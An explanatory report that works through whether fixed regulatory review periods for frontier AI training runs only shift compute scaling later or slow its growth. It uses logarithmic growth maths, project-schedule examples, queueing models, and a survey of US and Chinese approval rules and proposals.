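# Do fixed approval delays slow the growth of AI scaling or only shift it later?

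## A constant lag and a slower growth rate: what the question means

Companies train their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in very large computations that occupy data centres full of specialised chips for months. Some proposals would require a company to get government permission before starting one, and officials might take 90 days to review each application. This fixed wait could have either of two effects. Every model might arrive 90 days late while the pace of improvement stays the same, which is a constant lag. Or the waits might add up, so that each year the best models fall further behind the schedule they would have followed without the waits, which is slower growth. The length of the wait does not determine which of these happens.

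### Training runs, compute and the frontier

A training run is one continuous computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into it, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Training compute has risen fast. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its later model GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks such figures, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though larger undisclosed runs may well exist.

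Raw compute understates progress because researchers also find algorithms that reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the algorithms' efficiency relative to a reference. For example, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with algorithms twice as efficient as the reference counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The frontier is the most capable model that exists at a given date. Developers usually have a finished model for some time before outsiders can use it, so the internal frontier, which includes unreleased models, is ahead of the public one. Capability is hard to measure on a single scale, so analysts often track compute instead. Epoch AI counts a language model as a frontier model if it was among the five largest by compute when it was released. Poleg charts the largest estimated training run up to each month, which is closer to the meaning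 used here. Both measures use compute as a proxy for capability, based on the observation that models trained with more compute and data reliably perform better. Belfield makes the same assumption and concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if it were wrong.

### What prior approval would require

Belfield sketches how approval might develop from lighter requirements. At first, companies would only notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later, a regulator could require a risk assessment before the run, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Nuclear plant operators already have to write these. The developer would describe the capabilities and dangers it expects, how it will protect the model against theft, and how it plans to test it. In the last stage, the run could not start until the regulator approved it, as is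 already the case for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. The review period, written τ, is the fixed time between a complete application and permission to proceed.

A regulator also has to decide which runs need permission. Compute is a convenient criterion because the developer can state it in advance, whereas a model's capabilities are often known only after training. The common threshold for extra scrutiny is now 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the first notable model above it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and that on current trends there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A threshold left at 10²⁶ would therefore soon cover many runs well behind the frontier, and Belfield expects it to rise over time. The choice of threshold matters less for the pace of the frontier, since the largest runs would exceed any threshold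 a regulator is likely to set.

A release gate applies after training. The developer can train the model without permission but needs the regulator's approval to deploy it. This delays the public frontier but does not directly delay the internal one. While it waits, the company can study the finished model and perhaps use it in its own research, which a company still waiting for permission to train cannot do.

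### Two lines on a logarithmic plot

As an example, suppose frontier training compute grows fivefold each year and every run undergoes a 3-month review. Assume for now that the review delays each run by the full 3 months, although in practice some of it will overlap with work the developer had to do anyway.

Now plot training compute against time, with the vertical axis marked so that each step up multiplies compute by ten. On a logarithmic axis like this one, steady exponential growth is a straight line, because equal stretches of time bring equal multiplications. Growth of 5 times a year climbs 0.7 of a step each year. If C₀ is the compute of the frontier run at the start and t is the time in years, the undelayed line is

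C(t) = C₀ × 5^t

Under a constant lag, the frontier at any date stands where it would have stood 3 months, or 0.25 years, earlier:

C_lag(t) = C₀ × 5^(t − 0.25) = C(t) / 5^0.25 ≈ C(t) / 1.5

This is the same line moved to the right. Its slope has not changed, and at every date the frontier has 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the compute it would have had. Under slower growth the line starts from the same point and climbs less steeply. With a slope 20 percent lower it is

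C_slow(t) = C₀ × 5^(0.8t)

which works out at about 3.6 times a year. A milestone that the undelayed frontier would reach in T years now takes T / 0.8, or 1.25 times as long.

The 20 percent refers to the slope on the logarithmic plot, not the yearly growth factor. Slowing from 5 times a year to 4 times a year cuts the yearly factor by 20 percent but lowers the slope by only 14 percent, so growth that would have taken ten years takes 11.6.

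| Frontier compute, relative to the start | No review | Constant lag of 3 months | Growth 20 percent slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1 year | 1.25 years | 1.25 years |
| 25 times | 2 years | 2.25 years | 2.5 years |
| 3,125 times | 5 years | 5.25 years | 6.25 years |
| 9.8 million times | 10 years | 10.25 years | 12.5 years |

The two kinds of delay are the same length in the top row, so an observer who saw only the first milestone arrive 3 months late could not tell them apart. By the last row they differ by 27 months. A forecaster who is confident of a constant lag can add 3 months to every date, but slower growth stretches the whole forecast, so a ten-year forecast becomes one of 12.5 years. The difference matters just as much to a government that wants the review to gain time. It gains 3 months once from a constant lag, however long the rule stays in force, but gains more each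 year if growth is slower.

That a constant ratio of compute should amount to a constant time is perhaps not obvious, because the gap in absolute terms keeps growing. Say the undelayed frontier would stand at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lagged frontier then stands at 3.3 × 10²⁶, a shortfall of 1.7 × 10²⁶. Two years later the figures are 1.25 × 10²⁸ and 8.4 × 10²⁷, and the shortfall has grown 25-fold. But the lagged frontier needs the same 3 months to make up either shortfall, since at 5 times a year it takes 3 months to multiply compute by 1.5 from any starting level. In general, if compute grows by a factor g each year, a ratio r between two frontiers corresponds to

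ln r / ln g years

and with r = 1.5 and g = 5 this gives 0.25. On an ordinary, non-logarithmic axis the two curves would seem to draw apart, and a reader could easily take a constant lag for slower growth. When growth really is 20 percent slower, the ratio itself widens, from 1.4 after one year to 5 after five years and 25 after ten.

The conversion from months to a compute ratio holds only while the growth rate stays the same. If compute grows threefold a year, a 3-month lag corresponds to a ratio of 1.3, so a lag is better defined in months. The ratio also changes if we count effective compute, which includes algorithmic progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year on top of the growth in raw compute, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and a 3-month lag would correspond to a ratio of about 2. This assumes that the review delays algorithms as much as computation,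 which is doubtful, because researchers can keep improving algorithms while an application is pending.

The example's growth rate of 5 times a year matches the estimate for frontier language models since 2020 in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on November 5. This rate is equivalent to a doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, which would put the ratio for a 3-month lag between 1.41 and 1.57. For AI models since 2010, Epoch AI measures growth of 4.4 times a year, for a ratio of 1.45.

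Training compute may not keep growing at its past rate. On the same dashboard, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5 times a year, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips forever. Developers have also been training for longer, which accounts for about a third of the scaling since 2018. Epoch AI notes that an end to this trend could slow the growth of compute after 2027, although developers could respond by using more chips at once. The general expectation on the dashboard is that current trends will last through 2030. If a slowdown of this kind did happen, it would have nothing to do with regulators. The right comparison for a delayed frontier is therefore the path it would have taken without the review, which may not follow the past trend.

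### A single pause and a recurring review

Delays also differ in how often they occur. A one-off pause causes a constant lag if work resumes at the old rate from the point where it stopped. The line shifts to the right by the length of the pause, or by less if developers partly catch up afterwards. A recurring review applies to every run and can cause either a constant lag or slower growth. If developers can prepare and submit one run while others are still training, each run may be 3 months late without the lag ever exceeding 3 months. If each run has to wait for its predecessor and then for approval, the delays accumulate. A year between successive models becomes 15 months, which is the 20 percent slower growth shown in the table.

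A bill now before the US Congress contains delays of both sorts. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set up clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would happen once, for an unknown length of time, while the reviews would continue indefinitely. *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reports that companies would need authorization to develop qualifying models and approval to deploy them. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, also describes a permit system, in which the head of the agency could change the threshold for "advanced" AI as the technology develops.

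Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a more irregular power. The law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model by emergency order after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could stop one company while its rivals carried on. The running example excludes these cases and assumes that the review covers all frontier developers equally. Otherwise, a developer outside the rule could take over the frontier, and the delay to everyone else would reveal little about the frontier. No single country's law can guarantee equal coverage, so the assumption must be revisited once real capability data are available.

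### Where approval stood in late 2026

As of early December 2026, federal arrangements in the United States covered the release of AI models and did not require permission to train them. The main one is Executive Order 14409 of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Under its terms, the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing of model development or release. An earlier version set the window at 90 days, but the administration shortened it after industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

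The practice may not be fully voluntary. OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.6 models to a limited preview at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress cites a July 8 report that the administration had since cleared a broad launch. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the administration finalized its testing framework in August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot be sure which models it covers. Even as Conner describes it, however, the system licenses finished models.

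The newer initiatives follow the same pattern. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would require reviews, but before deployment. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* gives the evaluation period as 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. On December 3, the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include getting permission before training.

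The Sanders and Casar bill is the clearest exception, and it was still in committee in the autumn. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form the Democrats' AI legislation will take. Crowell & Moring add that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

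## Working out how much waiting time a review adds

In the running example, every run starts 3 months late because its review takes 3 months. Actual developers could often avoid part of that wait by applying while they still have other work to do before the run. How much they avoid depends on when the review happens during a model's development and on what the application must contain.

### From data centre to release

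Work on a new frontier model usually starts with hardware. The developer, or a cloud company it rents from, builds a data centre, connects it to a power supply, fills it with chips and checks that the chips work together as one cluster. Meanwhile, researchers settle the training recipe, which covers the model's structure, the data mix and the training algorithm's settings. They test ideas on small models first because a mistake there wastes little computing power.

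The large computation comes next, starting with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text and other data. This produces a base model. In reinforcement learning, the base model then attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to success. Next, the company tests the model for dangerous abilities and checks its safeguards. Staff normally use the model for a while before release.

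As of March 2025, training a state-of-the-art system took about 3 months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author presents as a rough research note. Developers rarely disclose how long the other stages take, so the schedules below use assumed round numbers: 18 months to build and fill the data centre, 90 days for pre-training, 60 for reinforcement learning, 30 for testing and 30 for internal use before release. A forecaster with better figures can use them in the same formula.

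### The critical path

The critical path of a project is the chain of steps that sets its finish date. A delay to any step on the path delays the whole project, but a step off the path can run somewhat late without doing so. Pre-training needs both a working cluster and a settled recipe, so it can't start until the later of the two is ready. If the cluster takes 18 months to build and the experiments to settle the recipe take 12, construction is on the critical path and the recipe has 6 months to spare. A 3-month review of the recipe would therefore not delay pre-training.

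To put this generally, let S be the date on which everything except permission is ready, and A the earliest date on which the developer can submit a complete application. Without a review, the run starts on S. With one, it starts on S or on A + τ, whichever is later. The difference is

added delay = max(0, τ − (S − A))

The head start, S − A, is the time between the earliest possible application and being ready to start. Once the head start is as long as the review, the added delay is zero, and filing even earlier doesn't save any more time.

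If the experiments take 17 months, the head start shrinks to 1 month and the review adds 2. If they take 20 months, the recipe is ready last, so there is no head start and the review adds the full 3 months. A company that builds quickly, or reuses a cluster it already has, therefore loses more time to the same review than one still waiting for its cluster to be built.

The table below gives dates for the two extremes, assuming a 90-day review and a cluster that is ready on October 1, 2027. In the first schedule, the company settles its recipe early and applies while workers are still installing chips. In the second, the cluster has just finished running another project, and the company completes its recipe and application only on October 1.

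| Milestone | Filed during construction | Filed when the cluster is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Complete application | July 3, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Cluster ready | October 1, 2027 | October 1, 2027 |
| Permission, start of pre-training | October 1, 2027 | December 30, 2027 |
| End of pre-training | December 30, 2027 | March 29, 2028 |
| End of reinforcement learning | February 28, 2028 | May 28, 2028 |
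| End of testing, start of internal use | March 29, 2028 | June 27, 2028 |
| Public release | April 28, 2028 | July 27, 2028 |

In the first schedule, the company trains and releases the model on the same dates as without a review. In the second, every step from pre-training onwards happens 90 days later, though the company can use the cluster for other work in the meantime. Most cases would fall between the two. If the company applied on September 1, 30 days before the planned start of the run, the run would begin on November 30, 60 days late.

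These dates assume that the company knows when its cluster will be ready, but construction schedules slip, and the uncertainty adds some delay. Suppose the review takes 90 days and the company files 90 days before the expected date, but the cluster is equally likely to be ready 30 days early or 30 days late. If the cluster is early, the run waits 30 days for permission. If it is late, the review adds no delay, but having permission early doesn't save any time either. The average added delay is therefore 15 days, even though the average head start equals the review period. A cautious developer would file earlier than the formula suggests.

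How early a developer can file depends largely on what the application requires. A developer could write most of a safety case like Belfield's months ahead. But if the regulator also wanted to inspect the finished data centre's security before accepting the application, the developer would get no head start. Requests for missing information also reduce the head start, because the review period starts only once the application is complete.

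The waiting time a review adds can depend on whether it runs alongside a company's other work or starts afterward. On November 30, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reproduces the statement. No regulator imposed this delay. If a 90-day review had run alongside six weeks of such work, it would have added only 48 days. If the regulator had insisted on seeing the completed improvements first, the review would have added the full 90 days.

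### Four places to put the review

The same formula works for a review at any stage if S now stands for the date when the developer is ready to take the step that needs permission. The table applies a 90-day review to the first schedule above, assuming the developer files each application as early as the stage allows.

| Position of the review | Start of the 90 days | Internal frontier | Public frontier |
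|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | July 3 to October 1, 2027 | 0 to 90 days late | 0 to 90 days late |
| During pre-training | October 1, 2027 | On time | On time |
| Before internal use | February 28, 2028 | 60 days late | 60 days late |
| Before release | February 28, 2028 | On time | 30 days late |

A review before training moves both frontiers by the same amount, since nobody can use or release a model that does not exist yet.

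A regulator could study a pre-training run while it continues and give its verdict before reinforcement learning begins. A 90-day review would then end just as pre-training does and add no waiting time. But a refusal would come after the company has paid for the computation and trained a base model that someone could steal. If the regulator instead stopped the run halfway to examine the model, the head start would be zero and both frontiers would shift later by the full 90 days.

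A review before internal use applies to a finished model that the company's own staff are not yet allowed to use. For this position, the table dates the internal frontier from the first permitted use, because a model that nobody is allowed to use contributes nothing to research, although strictly the frontier advances when the model is finished. The public frontier also slips by 60 days, assuming the company still wants a month of internal use before release.

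Amodei's outline of possible legislation contains a narrower version of this gate. According to Common Dreams, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones. Staff could presumably use the model for other purposes during that time, and the wait would not necessarily delay its release.

A release gate has almost no effect on the internal frontier, and it delays the public frontier by less than the review period if the regulator can start while the company does its own testing. In the example, 60 days pass between the end of reinforcement learning and the planned release, so a 90-day review adds 30 days and a 30-day review adds none. These figures assume that the regulator accepts the model as soon as training ends. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation, would have the government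 evaluate a model's safeguards along with its capabilities. If the safeguards were ready only at the end of testing, 30 days before the planned release, a 90-day review would delay the release by 60 days.

One report suggests that the current American release review may also limit internal use. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) describes a 30-day period in which company employees have only limited use of new models while the government examines them in secure environments. The article relays an Axios account based on three unnamed sources, and the claim is hard to confirm because the framework is classified. If it is correct, the review could delay companies' full use of their own newest models by up to 30 days.

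### The cost of a frozen design

Filing early has a drawback if the permit covers only the exact recipe in the application, because the company cannot use better algorithms that researchers find during the review. At least τ passes between the application and the start of the run, so the run begins with methods that are at least 3 months old, even in the schedule where the review adds no delay.

If algorithms become a times as efficient each year, methods of age τ cost a factor of a^τ in effective compute, with τ in years. At 3 times a year, a 3-month review costs

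3^0.25 ≈ 1.3

The run performs as if it had about three quarters of its compute. This assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, which is uncertain. Forethought models a future in which algorithms double in efficiency every month, and describes this as roughly ten times as fast as progress in early 2025. That implies a doubling about every ten months, or growth of 2.3 times a year, in which case a 3-month delay would reduce the run's effective compute by a factor of 1.2. If AI sped up research so that efficiency rose tenfold a year, the same delay would reduce it by a factor of 1.8.

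Part of this loss would occur without any review, since a developer has to stop changing the recipe some time before a large run. If it normally stops 30 days ahead, a 90-day review makes the methods only 60 days older than they would have been, so the review accounts for a factor of 1.2.

The loss of efficiency can also be expressed in months. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a ratio of 1.32 corresponds to ln 1.32 / ln 15, or about 0.1 years. A company that files early with a frozen design is therefore 1.2 months behind, even though its run starts on time. If it files only when its cluster is ready, and the design is still frozen, it is the full 3 months behind. If it may update the recipe while it waits, it recovers 1.2 of those months and is 1.8 behind. A company that files early and may amend its design freely does not fall behind at all. These figures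 assume that the company uses the same cluster for the same length of time in each case.

The company could also use better algorithms to finish sooner. Forethought points out that efficiency gains let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithms became 1.3 times as efficient during the wait, a 90-day run would take about 68 days. The originally planned model would then arrive 68 days late instead of 90.

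How far amendments reduce the loss depends on which ones the regulator accepts. If the developer can change its methods until two weeks before the start, the loss falls to about 4 percent. But unlimited amendments would defeat the purpose of the review, because the run that takes place would not be the one the regulator approved. As a compromise, the regulator could approve limits instead of an exact plan, such as a maximum amount of compute, the permitted kinds of data and a required level of security. The developer could then adopt new methods without a new application, as long as it stayed within those limits.

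### What counts as a training run

A rule that requires a review "per training run" is ambiguous because developers no longer make a model in one run. They pre-train a base model once and then improve it repeatedly with reinforcement learning, often releasing several versions. They may also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a particular purpose. Each of these computations could count as a run if it improves the model substantially.

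Suppose a company spends 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a base model, and over the next year does six reinforcement-learning runs on it, each of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rule that covers single computations above 10²⁶ FLOP would require a review only for the pre-training. A rule that covers any model whose total training exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP would require one for all seven computations, because each reinforcement-learning run adds to a model that is already over the threshold. Seven 90-day reviews in sequence would take 630 days, far longer than the year the company had planned for the six runs.

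A company could get around the rule for single computations by stopping pre-training just below the threshold and resuming it later as a separate run. It could also shift its spending towards reinforcement learning. The review would then delay new base models, but the frontier would keep advancing through improvements to old ones. Counting total compute prevents both, but it also brings small changes under review.

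The Sanders and Casar bill applies its threshold to the system. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version generally covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune them during the initial pause. Under that wording, even a very small fine-tuning run would be illegal if the underlying model met the threshold.

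OpenAI wants the law to set clear thresholds for when a later version of a model needs a new evaluation. A threshold could be based on measured capability, such as a certain rise in the model's score on hacking tests. This works well for a review before release, when evaluators can test the new version, but less well for a review before training, when the developer can only predict what the run will achieve.

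Executive Order 14409 also applies to models rather than runs. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their abilities in cyberattack and defence. The order does not define the term, as Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, so it is unclear from its text how many versions of one base model would need a review. According to the text in the Federal Register, developers can ask about a model still under development, so they can find out whether it faces a review before they finish it.

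The number of reviews matters as much to a forecast as their length. If only each new base model needs a review, reinforcement learning can continue at its own pace. If every improvement needs one, τ falls within a much shorter cycle, so less of the wait can overlap with other work. A regulator could also approve a whole year's runs at once, which would mean one review a year however the developer divides the work.

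### Review periods in actual rules and proposals

The reviews now in force or under discussion, nearly all of them at release, are mostly shorter than 90 days.

| Rule or proposal | Length | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Up to 30 days | Before release to other trusted partners |
| Secure AI Act, S. 5061 (bill) | At least 21 days | Before the model enters interstate or foreign commerce |
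| American AI Security Act (bill) | 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Before deployment |
| Evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (OpenAI's proposal) | A period for Congress to set | Before public release |
| China's filing of generative AI services | 30 working days for a complete algorithm filing | Around public launch |
| Amodei's outline | 60 to 90 days | Before a new model helps to develop successors |
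| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Open-ended pause, then permits | Before training, modification or fine-tuning |

Some industry officials pushed for 14 days before the administration settled on 30 for the executive order, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release, but they would not need the government's approval to release it, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

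The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI's proposal would give CAISI a deadline set by law, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed it. The period in the table is therefore the longest a developer would have to wait, however many models were in the queue. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would have real force only once CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release.

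China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers of services that could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The filing follows 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give the authorities 30 working days, or about six weeks, to register a complete application. The measures cover services offered to the public, so a company can develop and use a model internally without filing.

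Anthropic's draft bill works differently from all of these. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophic harm. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly, but the summary mentions no fixed wait for every model. If there is none, most models would face no added delay, and a few might face a long one.

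A 90-day review before training, as in the running example, would thus go well beyond current practice. Only Amodei's outline includes a fixed wait of that length, and it would begin after training. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act applies before training, but its pause has no fixed length.

Actual delays also don't always match written review periods. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that the government's process had no defined timelines in the two months after the executive order. During that period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and the restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 lasted two weeks. Neither delay had a length published in advance, and without one it is hard for a company to file early enough to absorb the wait. The voluntary review does have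 a public upper limit, and Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access.

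## Runs reviewed in parallel: when the delay is a constant lag

The added delay applies to each run separately. Over several years, the frontier's lag doesn't grow if developers can have several applications open at once and the size of each run depends only on the chips and money available when they plan it.

### Deriving the lag

Let C(s) be the compute of the largest run that chips and money allow on date s. Suppose a developer applies on the day it is ready, waits the full review period and then carries out exactly the run in its application. A run that starts on date t then has the size that was possible τ earlier, so the frontier is

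C_lag(t) = C(t − τ)

This is the shifted line from the running example. Over a year it grows by a factor of C(t + 1 − τ) / C(t − τ), which equals 5 for any τ. A two-year review would leave the frontier two years behind, but it would still grow fivefold a year. If developers file early, the added delay replaces τ.

The derivation assumes that chip supply and funding keep growing at their old rates during the wait. This is plausible for chips over a few months, since factories keep producing them whether or not a particular run has permission. Funding is less certain, because investors may react to the review.

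### Throughput and latency

Suppose that every 2 months some developer is ready to start a record-sized run, and that each review takes 3 months. Reviewers can keep up if they can work on two applications at once, even though each new application arrives before they finish the last one.

Latency is how long one application takes to get through the review, and throughput is how many applications get through each year. The table shows a year of applications. At fivefold annual growth, each run is 5^(1/6), or 1.31, times as large as the one before.

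| Size of run | Ready and applied | Start after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | January 1, 2028 | April 1, 2028 |
| 1.31 | March 1, 2028 | June 1, 2028 |
| 1.71 | May 1, 2028 | August 1, 2028 |
| 2.24 | July 1, 2028 | October 1, 2028 |
| 2.92 | September 1, 2028 | December 1, 2028 |
| 3.82 | November 1, 2028 | February 1, 2029 |
| 5.00 | January 1, 2029 | April 1, 2029 |

Without a review, each run would start on the date in the middle column. With a review, every run starts 3 months later, but runs still start every 2 months, or six times a year, and the frontier still takes a year to grow fivefold.

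In March 2028, two applications are under review. In April there is one, in May there are two again, and the average is 1.5. Little's law, a standard result in queueing theory, gives this average directly:

number under review = arrival rate × review time = 0.5 a month × 3 months = 1.5

The law also holds when applications arrive irregularly, as long as the backlog does not keep growing. An agency can use it to plan staffing. If the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP grows steadily between Epoch AI's projections for 2027 and 2030, about 94 will appear in 2029. With a 3-month review for each, the agency would have about 23 applications open at any time. Epoch AI warns that numbers like these could make the threshold hard to operate after a few years. A threshold that rose with the frontier would keep the workload much smaller.

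### Dependent runs, full queues and longer reviews

The lag stays constant only if later runs do not need the results of earlier ones, since otherwise the waits add up. Sharing a cluster is less of a problem, because the developer can apply for approval of the next run while the current one is still running.

Reviewers also need enough capacity. Suppose the law promises a 3-month review for every run, but six applications arrive each year and the agency can finish only five. The backlog grows by one application a year, and each takes the agency 2.4 months, so the wait gets 2.4 months longer every year. Approved runs start 2.4 months apart instead of 2. If developers keep to the sizes in their applications, the frontier grows by a factor of 5^(5/6), or about 3.8, a year, and its slope is 17 percent lower.

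Developers or officials could prevent this slowdown. The frontier depends only on the largest runs, so developers could apply for five larger runs a year instead of six, or the agency could review the largest runs first. Most of the delay would then fall on smaller runs.

Even an agency with spare capacity can have long queues, because applications sometimes arrive close together. In the simplest textbook model, applications arrive at random, reviewers handle one at a time, and reviews vary randomly in length. The average time from application to decision is then

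1 / (yearly capacity − yearly arrivals) years

If developers submit six runs a year, an agency that can review ten a year takes 3 months per run on average, and one that can review seven takes 12 months. A steady 12-month wait is still a constant lag. Growth slows only while the wait is lengthening, for example because submissions increase faster than staff. If developers may go ahead once a deadline passes, as under the American AI Security Act, an overloaded agency has to review runs less thoroughly instead of taking longer.

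A review period can also lengthen by design, if larger models need more tests. Say it lasts τ for a run of today's size and gets k years longer with each tenfold increase in compute. Compute that grows fivefold a year goes through 0.7 of a tenfold increase each year, so a milestone due in T years arrives after

T + τ + 0.7kT = τ + (1 + 0.7k) × T

τ alone adds a constant lag, but the factor multiplying T stretches the whole schedule. If each tenfold increase adds 3 months to a review that starts at 3 months, k is 0.25 and growth falls from 5x to about 3.9x a year. A milestone due in ten years would take twelve. If the review lengthened from 3 to 6 months and stayed there, growth would return to 5x a year and the lag would settle at 6 months.

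### Epoch AI's case for lengthening delays

Some physical delays already lengthen with scale. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, published by Epoch AI in September 2025, examines the time between planning a new model and deploying it. Renting chips takes almost no time, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion data centre takes 1 to 2 years. An investment of $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take 4 to 5 years. Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in compute.

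Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate, $15 billion would reach $1 trillion in 5.3 years, giving the company a trillion-dollar cluster around the end of 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay it to around 2035.

The 2035 date depends on each round of investment waiting for the one before, so that the extra lead time delays every round. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so lead times would be 1.8 years longer by the end. If this delayed the cluster only once, it would arrive in late 2032. If the rounds happen one after another, once a year, the extra waits are about 4, 8, 12, 16 and 21 months, which add up to 5 years. About 3 of those years therefore come from the dependence between rounds. Epoch AI does argue for such a sequence, because it expects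 investors to fund one stage and look at the returns before deciding on the next.

The forecast also depends on the estimate of a year per tenfold increase. Near the end of the article, Epoch AI puts the figure at 8 months and calls 4 months plausible. The same calculation gives 2034 with 8 months and 2032 with 4. Some projects are also much faster than the typical lead time. xAI, for example, finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument applies to a company's whole stock of compute, and Epoch AI noted that training runs could keep growing fivefold for another one or two years if companies devoted a larger share of that stock to training.

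These lead times would slow growth even without government review. They would also make a fixed review easier to accommodate, because developers could start it further in advance.

### Why the lag can be shorter than the review

Even a developer that files late may not lose the full 3 months, because it can gather more chips while it waits. In the schedule above, each run keeps the size stated in its application. If the permit allowed a larger run, the developer that applied on January 1 could start on April 1 with 1.5 times as much compute, which is what a frontier run would have had on that date without a review. The only loss would then be the 3 months after the rule took effect, when nobody could start a run.

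Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when a later start is worthwhile. They consider a developer that has to finish training by a fixed date T and must choose a starting date S. A later start gives it better chips but less time to use them. If chips bought on date S perform H(S) operations per dollar per year, each dollar buys

H(S) × (T − S)

operations by the deadline. When H grows by a factor of e^g each year, this product is largest if the run lasts 1/g years. A developer that trains for longer will lose to a competitor that starts later with better equipment.

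With estimated hardware progress alone, g is 0.281 and the best run length is 3.6 years. Budgets were growing much faster than chips were improving, so including budget growth raises g to 1.31 and shortens the best run length to 9.1 months. Including algorithmic progress as well shortens it to 6.5 months. In a case added in May 2026, where developers can also install new chips partway through a run, the best length is 10.2 months.

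In the same model, suppose a review delays the start of the 9.1-month run by 3 months but the deadline stays the same. The developer then trains for 6.1 months on a cluster 1.39 times as powerful, so it gets 93 percent of the original compute. Ordinary growth makes up the missing 7 percent in about 19 days. For a run planned for 3 months, the same delay would use up all the time before the deadline.

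*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, written for a 2023 mentorship programme, casts doubt on whether developers plan this way. Most of its tests use 95 past training runs. The chips in these runs were on average 2.54 years out of date and gave about half as much computation per dollar as the best available. Members of EleutherAI, a research group, said they and other researchers rarely considered delaying a run to get better hardware. The longest run lasted 6 months, which is within most of the predicted limits but exceeds the tightest one.

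The largest runs in this analysis are those above 10²⁰ FLOP, a millionth of today's common regulatory threshold, so the findings may not apply to frontier runs. They suggest that a 3-month wait would seldom bring better chips, since new chips come out only every one or two years. A developer is more likely to benefit from a wait by installing more chips of the same kind.

Training runs have also become longer since 2022. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that their length has been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and considers runs much longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. With longer runs, developers could make up for more of a late start by shortening the run.

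### Two models of a pause

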